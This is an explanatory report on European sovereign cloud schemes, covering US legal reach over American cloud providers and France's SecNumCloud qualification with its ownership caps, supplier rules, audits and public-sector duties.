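# European sovereign cloud schemes and local joint ventures as conditions on US cloud providers

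## What are Europe's sovereign cloud schemes meant to protect against?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service that its seller presents as under the legal or operational control of the customer's country or the European Union. How much control the customer gets varies by offer. In some, a European company owns the data centres and chooses the software, while in others an American company owns and runs everything but promises to keep the data and staff in Europe.

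Three American firms supply most of Europe's cloud computing, and US law gives the US government powers over those firms wherever they do business. Several European states want to use the technology without being exposed to those powers. France has gone furthest. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, writes a security standard for cloud services called SecNumCloud, which has excluded providers under non-European control since March 2022. Google and Microsoft responded by supplying their software to French-run companies.

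The French scheme is also relevant to AI governance because it makes access to part of France's market depend on conditions that an ally's largest technology companies do not meet on their own. A state could try to do the same with AI safety conditions, such as testing before release, which are meant to limit harm from the AI model itself.

### What the hyperscalers sell

The very large cloud companies, here Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They rent out computing at three levels. Infrastructure services provide processing power, storage and network connections, on which the customer installs its own operating system and programs. Platform services add components, such as a database, that the provider maintains and the customer builds on. Software services are finished applications, such as the email and word processing in Microsoft 365.

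Higher-level cloud services require the provider's software to read more of the customer's data. A hospital that rents only storage can encrypt its files before uploading them, but this is harder with hosted email because the provider's software has to sort, search and display the messages.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The market was worth €61 billion in 2024, six times its size in 2017. European providers more than tripled their revenue over those years, but their share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each. Worldwide, the three American firms hold 63 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

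The dispute over sovereign cloud is about who can give orders to the company that runs the data centres, rather than where data is stored. US cloud providers already run more than 140 hyperscale data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*, so a French ministry that wants its files on European soil can get that from AWS today.

Such orders create two risks. One is foreign access, in which a government obtains the customer's data, harming confidentiality, possibly without the customer ever noticing. The other is cut-off, often called a kill switch, in which a government or supplier harms continuity by stopping the service or the updates that keep it safe. Damien Lucas, head of the French cloud provider Scaleway, argued before a National Assembly inquiry that public debate focuses too much on access, because losing cloud services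 is a more urgent problem for an economy than leaked data. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, by the inquiry's rapporteur, Chatelain (2026), gave both risks equal weight.

### How US law reaches data in Europe

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, deals with criminal investigations. It settled a dispute before the US Supreme Court over a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Under the act, investigators obtain a warrant or another order from a judge and serve it on the cloud provider, not the customer. A provider subject to US jurisdiction must then produce the data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. The provider can contest the order, but must hand over the data if the judge upholds it. The customer and the customer's own government might not be told.

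Possession and custody describe data on the provider's own machines, but control extends further. In other disputes over documents, US courts have taken control to mean a legal right to obtain them, and some courts also count the practical ability to do so. An American parent company can ordinarily instruct its European subsidiary, so data with the subsidiary is likely to count as under the parent's control. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, gave Chatelain's inquiry the widest reading, that the US authorities can reach any server in the world to which an American company has any form of access.

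FISA 702 is for gathering intelligence, so its targets need not be suspected of a crime. Congress added it in 2008 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The US Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise, for up to a year at a time, the targeting of foreigners they believe are outside the United States. A special court checks that the programme as a whole targets only non-Americans abroad, but it does not examine what the agencies want to know about each person. US providers must then help collect the communications. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans from being targeted in such searches, but Europeans in Europe have no equivalent protection.

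The best-known evidence that these duties bind in practice comes from the French Senate. On 10 June 2025 a committee of inquiry into public procurement heard two managers of Microsoft France, whom the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) names as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to *Not sovereign*, by the German technology site heise, Carniaux was asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies. He was asked whether he could guarantee that this data would never go to foreign authorities without the agreement of the French ones. He answered under oath that he could not. The company's representatives also acknowledged that Microsoft provides the data if compelled, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

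The testimony establishes a legal duty but doesn't show that Microsoft ever gave French public data to the US government. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told Chatelain's inquiry in May 2026 that the company never had. De Bilbao acknowledged one case in three years among private companies in Europe. An AWS representative said at the same session that no request had led AWS to give the US government business or government data held outside the United States. When Chatelain asked whether the companies must comply once a judge has upheld a demand, only Google's representative answered clearly, saying that Google cooperates with a judge, whether German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French.

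In the second half of 2025, the US government sent Microsoft 5,587 requests about users, according to the company transparency reports that Chatelain reviewed. Microsoft disclosed content in 16 percent of them and only metadata, such as senders, recipients and activity logs, in another 59 percent. Of the requests, 115 were for content stored outside the United States. Microsoft handed over content that business customers stored outside the country in response to three warrants, and one of those customers was European. The report for the first half of the year also lists one European company, a subcontractor of the US government. De Bilbao's figure of one case fits these reports only if both entries concern the same company.

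On this evidence, a European firm runs a small risk that a US criminal investigator will obtain its content from Microsoft. The evidence has large gaps, though. The breakdown leaves out metadata and private individuals, and US law lets companies publish only broad ranges for national security demands. For the first half of 2025, Google reported fewer than 500 FISA requests for content, covering at least 177,500 accounts. Microsoft also reported fewer than 500, covering at least 33,500 accounts. The companies do not give account holders' nationalities, so outsiders cannot work out how many are European.

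### Why European storage and encryption fall short

Storing data in Europe does not remove the risk of access, because both laws apply to the company wherever it keeps the data. American officials do not have to enter a building in Paris or Frankfurt, because the company receives the order in the United States and one of its engineers copies the file.

How much this matters depends on the data. In *Cloud* (2024), the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said the risk of disclosure was generally limited for non-sensitive data, particularly with providers from countries whose privacy protection the European Commission accepts as adequate. The United States has had that status since July 2023. The CNIL recommended a provider subject only to European law for large health databases, criminal records and data about children. The strictest sovereign cloud rules therefore target a fairly narrow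 class of data.

The hyperscalers' main answer is encryption, which makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. This works well when customers encrypt their files before upload, keep the key elsewhere and use the cloud only for storage, because a provider under a US order can then hand over only encrypted data. But most customers also want the cloud to process their data. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, explained to Chatelain's inquiry that processing requires the key to be in the cloud with the data, where the provider can access both.

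Google, Microsoft and AWS each offer technology meant to close this gap. Google lets customers deposit their encryption keys with an outside company such as Thales, the French defence and electronics group. Microsoft sells confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area of the machine. Data enters and leaves encrypted, and even the provider's administrators should have no way in. AWS builds a comparable isolation system, Nitro, into its servers. Its public affairs director argued that a company can hand over only what it can technically access. Strubel judged that confidential computing is currently neither reliable enough nor widely usable enough to remove the need to trust the provider.

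A US court might also order the provider to change its system to let investigators in. Chatelain considered this possible, but relied on a journalist's reading of American case law and cited no ruling against a cloud company, so the question remains open. Two other limits of encryption are more certain. The provider generates much of the metadata itself, in account records and connection logs, which a customer's file encryption does not hide. Encryption also does not help if the service is cut off.

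### How a service can stop

US law offers two main routes to a cut-off: sanctions, which single out persons and organisations, and export controls, which restrict products.

Sanctions begin with an executive order by the president, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list of names. Americans and American companies may no longer supply a listed person with goods or services, so a cloud provider complies by closing the person's account. According to Chatelain, the ban on dealing with the International Criminal Court's officials also applies to the foreign subsidiaries and employees of American companies.

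That court, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. The president issued Executive Order 14203 in response to its investigations of alleged crimes by American soldiers in Afghanistan and by the Israeli government in Gaza. The order at first covered only the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, later added ten more of the court's judges and prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, was added on 20 August 2025 for authorising arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister, Yoav Gallant.

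Guillou described the consequences to Chatelain's inquiry in April 2026. Booking and Expedia cancelled his hotel reservations, an American ticket site blocked him from buying a concert seat, and he lost access to the large music and film platforms. Google's representative confirmed that Guillou can no longer open a Gmail account or use Google's office software, even for private use. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the court, told the European Parliament in February 2026 that companies had blocked or closed her Apple, iCloud, Amazon and PayPal accounts without warning.

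Microsoft's role is in dispute. In May 2025 the press reported that Khan had lost his Outlook mailbox, but De Bilbao assured the inquiry that Microsoft had not cut off its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since a court can keep its contract while one official loses an account. Guillou had the impression that Microsoft's position had shifted over time, as it weighed its legal duties against the harm to its business. In October 2025 the court announced that it was working to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

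These cases show that US sanctions can cut off a European in Europe from digital services without notice, for work that European governments support. So far this has happened only to individuals, not to a state or ministry. Guillou considered the threat to individuals more dangerous, because a judge, a member of parliament or a competition official who fears the same treatment may decide differently.

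A European-owned supplier would not have solved all of Guillou's difficulties. Two French companies, AXA and MSH International, stopped reimbursing his medical costs, although nothing in the transactions was American. Guillou attributed this to their fear of trouble in the US market. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions laws it lists, but the Commission has not added the sanctions against the court to that list. France, Belgium and Slovenia want it to, while other member states fear American retaliation, particularly new tariffs.

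Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it exports a given technology. Giving a foreign national access to the technology can count as an export even when that person is in the United States (a "deemed export"). A supplier without a required licence has to stop providing the technology.

In June 2026 this happened to two frontier models, the term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 12 June the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*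 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It adds that such a ban also covers access through a customer's own software when that software sends requests to the model.

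The freeze lasted about three weeks, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Chatelain cited the episode as proof that the threat of a cut-off had become real. It does show that a cut-off is possible, since one letter stopped a service worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence of an intent to target Europe. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Everyone lost access, including Americans, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

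A general cut-off of a European country remains hypothetical. Chatelain described one in which American companies would stop selling and supporting software, and customers would lose the applications and data they keep in American clouds. A slower version would stop only the updates, leaving known security holes open. To gauge the possible damage, the inquiry looked at the events of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike grounded aircraft and forced hospitals to cancel operations. Strubel said that nobody today has a solution for a general loss of American or Chinese technology.

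De Bilbao called the probability of a cut-off extremely low or non-existent, and said a cut-off would be suicidal for Microsoft, given its European investments. The large American digital companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid one, since Europe may bring them about a third of their revenue. But a sanctions order or an export directive does not require their consent. Schrems reported that after the American threats over Greenland, the Danish army worried about losing access to Microsoft, AWS and Google in a conflict with the United States.

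### A Canadian order for data in France

Such orders can also come from countries other than the United States. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVHcloud, which describes itself as the largest European cloud provider, to give the Canadian federal police data linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia, according to heise's *Canadian Court*. The police wanted subscriber information and metadata for a national security investigation, but not the content of communications.

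The order named both the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary. The subsidiary said it did not have the records and could not make its parent produce them. The parent denied that a Canadian court had jurisdiction over it and said French law forbade it to comply. That law, of 26 July 1968, requires foreign authorities seeking evidence for legal proceedings to go through treaty channels. A company that ignores it faces a fine of €90,000, and an individual faces up to six months in prison, according to the French government's answer to Lachaud's parliamentary question, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. France offered to expedite a treaty request.

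A judge upheld the order against both companies. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, explains why. The subsidiary had "possession or control" of the data, a test close to the American one, partly because it had once helped the police with an IP address hosted in Germany. The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group has data centres there and presents itself on its website as one worldwide business. The judge accepted that the French law applied but saw little risk of prosecution, because France has rarely enforced it. The police could have used the treaty route but were not required to.

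The lawyer considers the ruling wrong because a subsidiary does not control its parent, and past cooperation does not prove a power to compel. These objections are serious, and they also show how much more exposed the American firms are. privacylawyer.ca accepts that a court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce records it controls, wherever they are. An American hyperscaler is indisputably within the jurisdiction of US courts, and it owns its European subsidiaries. A US court would therefore only have to reach from a parent down to its subsidiaries, whereas Canada had to stretch its law to reach from a subsidiary up to a foreign parent.

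Canadian authorities have since charged both OVH companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice, as OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July. The company intends to contest the charges. Whatever the outcome, French ownership and French servers did not stop a Canadian court from issuing an order against a group with a business in Canada. A rule on who may own a cloud provider does not prevent such orders unless it also covers what the provider owns abroad.

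### Four instruments

European states and the American companies have answered these risks with four kinds of arrangement. They differ in who is bound, and by whom:

- State qualification: ANSSI binds the company that offers a cloud service, which must satisfy SecNumCloud, including its cap on non-European shareholders, to obtain a time-limited approval for that service and to keep it.
- Local operator: a European-controlled company, such as S3NS with Google's technology or Bleu with Microsoft's, runs the American software in its own data centres and binds the American supplier by contract, while ANSSI binds the operator if it seeks qualification.
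- Provider-run European region: the American company binds itself, through its customer contracts and its own corporate structure, to run a separate cloud in Europe with European staff, as Amazon has done since January 2026 with its European Sovereign Cloud.
- Voluntary pledge: the American company binds itself by a public promise, for instance to resist a cut-off in court, and a customer can normally enforce only what the company has also written into a contract.

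## What does SecNumCloud require of a cloud provider?

SecNumCloud lists what a cloud service must do before ANSSI will qualify it. A provider applies for a specific service, an evaluator inspects it, and ANSSI decides. Most of the requirements are good practice, such as encrypting disks, vetting administrators and making daily backups. Their structure follows ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The rules that exclude US companies are in chapter 19.6, near the end, and take up less than two pages.

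In the text of the standard, *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), ANSSI justifies using one list of requirements for the whole market on the grounds that providers mostly sell ready-made packages, so a single customer can rarely negotiate its own security terms or organise regular audits. With a common standard, customers can rely on ANSSI's decision instead. A provider has to meet every requirement, so one with a shareholder the standard forbids fails even if its encryption is excellent.

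### From 2016 to version 3.2

ANSSI published a draft of the standard for comment in July 2014 and tested an interim version from March 2015. Version 3.0, of 8 December 2016, was the first to apply to providers. Version 3.1 adapted the standard to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. ANSSI's table dates version 3.1 to June 2016, which looks like a misprint because it is six months before version 3.0. *Trusted service providers*, a page by the French cloud company Cloud Temple, gives the year as 2018.

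Version 3.2 of SecNumCloud, dated 8 March 2022, added the protection from non-European law. It was still in use on 18 May 2026, when ANSSI qualified the French company Wimi's collaboration software under it (Wimi, 2026).

The English text in circulation, *SecNumCloud 3.2.a* on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, translates an earlier draft rather than this final version. The draft had looser ownership rules. It required only one of the provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment to be in the EU, and it barred foreign shareholders from holding a veto individually but not jointly.

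The draft was stricter on one point. It would have required providers to state in their contracts that customers' data was subject only to French and European law. The final text instead requires them to give customers, on request, their assessment of the risks from non-EU law. The Canadian order against OVHcloud suggests why even a French provider could not safely have signed the earlier wording.

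### Who may own the provider

Under clause 19.6.a, the provider's registered office, central administration and principal establishment must all be in an EU member state. The provider does not have to be French, so a Dutch or German company can apply.

Under clause 19.6.b, no shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and together such shareholders may not hold more than 39 percent. These limits apply to British, Swiss and Norwegian shareholders as well as American ones.

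Suppose a French company wants to offer a qualified cloud using an American supplier's software. The supplier owns 24 percent of the company and a Canadian pension fund owns 15 percent. The company meets the ownership rules because neither stake exceeds the individual cap of 24 percent and together they don't exceed the 39 percent cap on total non-EU ownership. If the fund raised its stake to 16 percent, the company would fail because the non-EU total would be 40 percent. It would also fail if the supplier held 25 percent and the fund held nothing.

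The caps cover indirect holdings, so the American supplier cannot avoid them by buying its shares through a subsidiary in Dublin. Chapter 19.6 gives no formula for stakes held through a chain of partly owned companies. For shares traded on a regulated market, it counts only non-EU shareholders who have declared their stakes under French disclosure rules, whose lowest threshold is 5 percent, so a listed provider does not have to trace small shareholders.

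A shareholder with a small stake can still have a contractual right to block decisions. Clause 19.6.b therefore also bars the non-EU shareholders, alone or together, from holding a veto under a contract or the company's articles, or from using either to appoint most members of its board or other governing bodies.

ANSSI does not explain why it chose 24 and 39 percent. The higher figure may come from French company law, which presumes that a shareholder with more than 40 percent of the votes controls a company if no other shareholder has more. Non-EU shareholders with a combined 39 percent could still vote together to block a change to the articles of a French public limited company, since that takes just over a third of the votes cast. Read literally, the veto ban does not stop them, because this power comes from the law and not from a contract or the articles.

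### What foreign suppliers may do

Chapter 19.6 treats suppliers very differently from owners. A qualified provider may buy software and services from American companies only if those companies cannot access the data or stop the service. Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the National Assembly's inquiry that every qualified offer relies to some degree on non-European technology, such as operating systems and databases (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

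Under clause 19.6.c, a supplier must not be technically able to obtain customers' data if it has its seat outside the EU or if a company outside the EU owns or controls it. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary would therefore count as foreign. A contractual promise not to look at the data is not enough. The rule covers customers' files and technical data that contains information about the customers, such as user identities, infrastructure logs, directories and access settings.

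Several of the technical chapters help a provider to meet this rule:

- Incoming software: the provider must be able to inspect updates and installation tools, and remove them if necessary, on its own equipment in a zone separate from the rest of the infrastructure (12.10).
- Outgoing information: the provider must be able to inspect what leaves the infrastructure, such as billing records and incident logs, and strip out confidential data (12.14).
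- Remote maintenance: a technician who has not passed the provider's background checks must connect through a secure gateway, while someone who has passed them watches in real time and can block any action (12.13).

Chapter 19.2 also requires the provider to store and process customer data and technical data in the EU, and to administer and monitor the service from there. The exception is customer support, which staff outside the EU may provide if the provider lists what they can do and supervises them from inside the EU. If these staff need to see a customer's data to solve a problem, the customer must first agree, and the staff must work through a supervised gateway.

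Clause 19.6.d covers the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off the provider. The supplier must either hold its own SecNumCloud qualification or guarantee the provider operating autonomy. The standard defines this as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills, or with services available from at least two other companies. If an American database firm stopped serving the provider, for instance, the provider would need engineers who could keep the database running, or at least two outside firms it could hire to do so.

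The definition does not require the two other companies to be European, so as written it would allow two American firms, even though a single US order could stop both. It also does not specify how long the provider must be able to keep operating. Strubel argued that a supplier with no part in daily operations cannot switch the service off, but he acknowledged that a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for any cloud.

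### The values clause and the duty to notify

Clause 19.6.e is much vaguer than the ownership rules. It requires the service to comply with the law on fundamental rights and with the EU's values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. In judging this, ANSSI may consider whether the provider has links with a foreign government or public body.

The standard does not define such links or set a threshold for them. The clause refers to foreign governments in general, so it could in theory also apply to a provider with ties to another EU state. ANSSI could even use it against a provider with no foreign shareholders. The clause therefore gives the agency discretion that the percentage limits do not, and its wording is broad enough that a state might try to use it to impose conditions on AI. But a refusal on this ground would be harder to defend in court than one based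 on a 40 percent shareholding, because the applicant could dispute what the values require of a cloud service.

Under clause 19.6.f, the provider must tell its customers within a month of any legal, organisational or technical change that might affect its compliance with chapter 19.6. The draft had no such clause. The notice matters because ownership can change much faster than a customer can move its data. If a non-EU investor bought a third of the provider, customers would learn of it while they still had time to plan.

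### Why a US company's European subsidiary fails

ANSSI would have to refuse a US hyperscaler's subsidiary in Paris, even if it had French directors and staff, data centres only in France and better security than any European competitor. The subsidiary would meet the rule on where a provider is based, but its American parent would hold 100 percent of the capital, when the limit is 24 percent, and could appoint the whole board.

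There is a security argument for the rule, although it can look like protectionism because it takes no account of how safe the service is. ANSSI states in the standard that SecNumCloud offers no strong technical guarantee against the provider's access to data, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection have to add encryption that they control. Strubel told the inquiry that the provider has to be European because it protects the data against third parties. A provider with an American parent would leave the data within reach of US courts.

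Strubel also said that exposure to foreign law has to be judged yes or no, and he rejected the idea that good marks elsewhere could compensate for it. Some cloud assessments, including one from the European Commission, add up scores for different aspects of sovereignty, so a service can score well overall and still be fully exposed to foreign law.

Better confidential computing would weaken the argument about data access, but the ownership rule would still be partly justified because an American parent could be ordered to stop its subsidiary's service.

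A qualified company may still own subsidiaries outside the EU, so the ownership rule does not close the gap that the OVHcloud case exposed. A Canadian subsidiary that helps run the service counts as a foreign supplier and must not be able to obtain the data, but its European parent has access. The standard requires the provider to list the remaining risks from foreign laws on data collection, and its management must formally accept them.

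### How ANSSI checks a service

ANSSI's *Processus de qualification d'un service* (2017) sets out four milestones for qualification. ANSSI accepts the application, then the evaluation plan, then the completed evaluation work, and finally decides whether to qualify the service. If ANSSI does not answer an application within two months, the application counts as refused.

The process is slow. Scaleway passed the first milestone in December 2024 and the second in July 2025, according to Scaleway's *SecNumCloud*, and was still being evaluated when it published that account. The account describes a document review followed by an on-site audit of the company's infrastructure, procedures and code.

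The applicant pays for the evaluation, which could tempt an evaluator to be lenient. To limit this risk, ANSSI has to approve the choice of evaluator and the tasks in advance, and its staff may watch the work on site. The evaluator sends its report to ANSSI, and may give the applicant a copy only if ANSSI agrees. The state can also investigate whether the people and companies behind the service are trustworthy.

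Sources count the requirements differently, so their totals vary widely. Strubel spoke of 1,200 control points and Wimi of more than 360 requirements, while a figure of 276 also circulates. The lowest figure is close to the number of lettered paragraphs in chapters 5 to 19, which is roughly 280. Of these paragraphs, 17 are only recommendations, which a provider can ignore and still qualify. Many of the others contain several duties, so counting each duty separately gives a higher total.

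ANSSI's evaluation grid adds further detail by setting out the minimum checks for each requirement, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* by LSTI, one of the companies that carry out the evaluations. ANSSI used to show the grid only to applicants who had passed the first milestone, and some may have been surprised by how thorough the checks were. The grid is now public, so providers can test themselves before applying.

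When an application succeeds, ANSSI issues a qualification decision. Its three-page *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) for the S3NS cloud names the service and the version of the standard, and attests that the service offers protection from non-European law. The decision is valid for three years, the longest period the procedure allows. The evaluation report is confidential, so customers have to rely on ANSSI's assessment of it.

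### Audits after qualification

Checks continue after the decision. Chapter 18.2 requires the provider to have a three-year audit programme, with at least one audit a year by a firm ANSSI has qualified for such work. Over that period, the auditors must examine a sample of the infrastructure's configuration, try to break into administration interfaces that are open to the internet, and review the security functions in any software the provider has written itself. LSTI's *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* also describes the yearly audits as mandatory.

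Any planned step that could compromise security, such as a reorganisation or a new infrastructure component, counts as a major change and triggers an additional independent review. ANSSI can also inspect the service, or send an evaluator to do so, at any time after giving written notice. The provider's contracts must include the customers' consent to these inspections.

Chapter 15.2 requires the provider to add an audit clause to its contract with every company that helps deliver the service, including software developers. The clause must allow an outside body to verify that the company meets the standard. This gives ANSSI access to American suppliers that have not applied for qualification themselves. If a supplier later refuses an audit, the standard's penalty falls on the European provider, which could lose its qualification. The pressure on the supplier depends on how much it earns from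 the partnership.

### How a provider can lose its qualification

The provider must report to ANSSI without delay any security incident, any loss of skills that the service needs, and any change of owner or legal structure at the provider or its direct subcontractors. ANSSI also relies on complaints, which anyone may submit, including customers and competitors.

If ANSSI finds that a provider has broken the rules, it can narrow the scope of the qualification, suspend it or withdraw it, depending on the severity of the breach. The provider has at least a month to respond before a withdrawal. Afterwards it has two months to appeal to ANSSI or to the administrative court in Paris, and the decision stays in force during an appeal to ANSSI.

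ANSSI can also warn customers about a service without withdrawing its qualification, by giving each service a colour. It recommends green services for new projects. Orange services are suitable only for customers who already use them, and customers of red services should start to leave. Services in these three colours are still qualified, so they satisfy a law that requires a qualified service. Black services are no longer qualified.

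Neither the standard nor the 2017 procedure provides for fines. The main penalty is losing customers, and chapter 19.1 makes it easier for them to leave. Every contract must let the customer terminate without penalty if the service loses its qualification, and must let the customer recover all its data in a documented format that works elsewhere. Moving is still expensive. Scaleway, which promotes open-source software as its own advantage, points out that a qualified provider may build its service on closed technology, and that a customer who has adapted its systems to it may find leaving prohibitively expensive.

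### What qualification does not certify

A qualification does not show that a service is fit for classified defence information or for the controlled equipment that protects the state's secrets, both of which fall under separate rules. It also does not prove compliance with the French state's information security policy. The customer has to work out what further requirements apply to health data and to documents marked for restricted distribution (*Diffusion Restreinte*), a level below classified.

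ANSSI also warns that virtualisation, which lets several customers share one machine, isolates them less well than physically separate machines would. The standard is intended for data where a security incident would have a "significant" consequence for the customer, and ANSSI does not present it as protection for a state's most sensitive secrets.

Finally, the qualification covers a named service, so a qualified provider may also sell unqualified ones. ANSSI updates its public catalogue of qualified products and services at least once a month, but it tells customers that choosing a provider from the list is not enough. It says they should also insist that the contract identify the service they are buying as the qualified one.

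## Who in France must use a qualified cloud, and how much business does that cover?

When a French state body entrusts particularly sensitive data to a private cloud provider, it must choose a service with a SecNumCloud qualification. In all other cases it has no duty to use a trusted cloud, as the government confirmed in January 2026 in its answer to a written question from the deputy Le Gall, *Dépendance de l'État français aux GAFAM pour les services cloud*. French law does not require cloud companies in general to hold the qualification. AWS, Microsoft and Google may sell throughout France, and a private company can normally choose an American cloud.

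A state body can also keep the data in its own data centres, and most ministries do so for most of their systems. The rule therefore applies only to sensitive data that the state decides to send outside.

### From instruction to binding order

The rule began with a prime minister's circular of 5 July 2021, which required ministries to use the cloud for every new digital project under a doctrine called *Cloud au centre* ("cloud at the centre"). For particularly sensitive data, they had to choose one of the state's own clouds or a commercial service with a SecNumCloud qualification or a European equivalent. Such data included citizens' personal data, economic data about French companies and applications for state employees, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Latombe, 2026), a report by the deputy who also chaired Chatelain's inquiry.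 The circular also required immunity from non-European law, eight months before ANSSI added the same requirement to its standard.

A second circular, of 31 May 2023, narrowed the rule so that sensitive data needed a qualified cloud only if a breach could cause one of a few listed harms. Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Court of Auditors, which examines French public spending, described the change under oath as a balance between France's demand for sovereignty and the European Commission's support for data exchange with the United States (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2026).

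Parliament put the narrower version into article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024. State bodies must "see to it" (*veillent à ce*) that the service protects their data from access by foreign authorities unless European or national law authorises it. Socialist deputies later proposed the stronger verb "guarantee" in an amendment published on the Assemblée nationale website.

The law left the security criteria to a decree, due within six months. France sent a draft to the Commission in January 2025, and nobody had objected by the end of the review period on 28 April, but the decree took another year. While it was pending, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu issued a circular on digital purchasing, dated 5 February 2026. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the circular repeated the SecNumCloud requirement for sensitive data but ranked sovereignty second among the state's purchasing priorities,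 after operational performance.

Lecornu signed Decree 2026-272 on 14 April 2026, almost 17 months after the deadline, and it took effect three days later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*, ANSSI must set the detailed security requirements, and providers must prove compliance through a qualification or an equivalent European certificate.

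In August, an order from the prime minister made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*). The order took effect around 22 August, judging by the date in Boero's *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (2026). The rule has gained legal force over five years, but it now covers less data.

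### Which data and which bodies

Article 31 applies only to data that meets two tests, which can be called the sensitivity test and the harm test.

Data meets the sensitivity test if the law protects it as secret or if the state needs it for an essential task. Protected secrets include medical records, details of private life, business secrets and government deliberations. Essential tasks include national security, public order and the protection of health and life. Data meets the harm test if a breach could damage public order, public security, intellectual property, or people's health or lives.

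The harm test leaves ministries a lot of discretion. One example is Virtuo, the education ministry's project for managing staff recruitment, training and assessment. The ministry abandoned its first tender after the 2021 circular appeared. It received two bids in the next tender and rejected the only qualified bid without examining it, because the price exceeded the budget. It chose Salesforce, an American company that acknowledged that foreign authorities could request customers' data. The CNIL and ANSSI gave negative opinions.

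The ministry could defend the choice under the 2023 circular. According to Chatelain, the ministry accepted that the data was particularly sensitive but decided that a breach would not cause any of the harms the circular lists. It was therefore judging whether its own purchase fell under the rule. The state has no central inventory of its sensitive data, and each ministry classifies its own. In February 2026 the state's digital directorate, Dinum, published a guide with examples, which may make such decisions easier to challenge.

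The duty covers the following bodies:

- State administrations, including the ministries.
- The state's operators, which are agencies and institutions that carry out public tasks. The 2026 budget lists 431.
- The national health data platform, which the law names individually.
- Six public interest groups, which are joint bodies set up by public partners. They include the digital health agency, the secure data access centre and the national register of social housing applications.

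The Premier ministre's draft decree, *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles*, listed ten such groups. The final version dropped five, including the AIDS research agency and a group dealing with radioactive sources, and added one. The draft also exempted classified defence systems and systems run by the intelligence services.

Much sensitive data remains outside the rule because a private company or a public body not covered by the rule holds it. Doctolib, a private service for booking medical appointments, collects detailed health information but does not have to use a qualified cloud. It falls under a separate certification for health data hosts. A March 2026 decree tightened the certification rules by regulating where hosts store the data, according to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), but the Court of Auditors wanted the certification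 to match SecNumCloud's protection from foreign law. Some companies use a qualified cloud voluntarily. The publisher of Pronote, the software most French secondary schools use to communicate with families, chose one for pupils' data.

The state requires private platforms approved to handle businesses' electronic invoices to choose a qualified cloud service if they use a cloud host, according to LSTI. The rule therefore covers data from companies that have no duty under article 31 themselves.

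### How a state body can get more time

A body can ask for a derogation if it had already started a project with a provider that does not meet the criteria. The minister responsible can grant it only with the prime minister's approval. The decision must be public and give reasons.

The final decree keeps the time limits in the draft. A derogation can last at most 18 months after an acceptable service becomes available in France. If no acceptable service exists, a body can get a one-year derogation and renew it until one becomes available.

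Much therefore depends on what counts as "acceptable". The 2023 circular defined an acceptable service as one whose drawbacks are bearable or can be offset. The draft decree gave more detailed criteria, including price, security, how well the service meets the body's needs and how easily it could leave. A ministry could thus argue that a qualified service exists but is too expensive to be acceptable.

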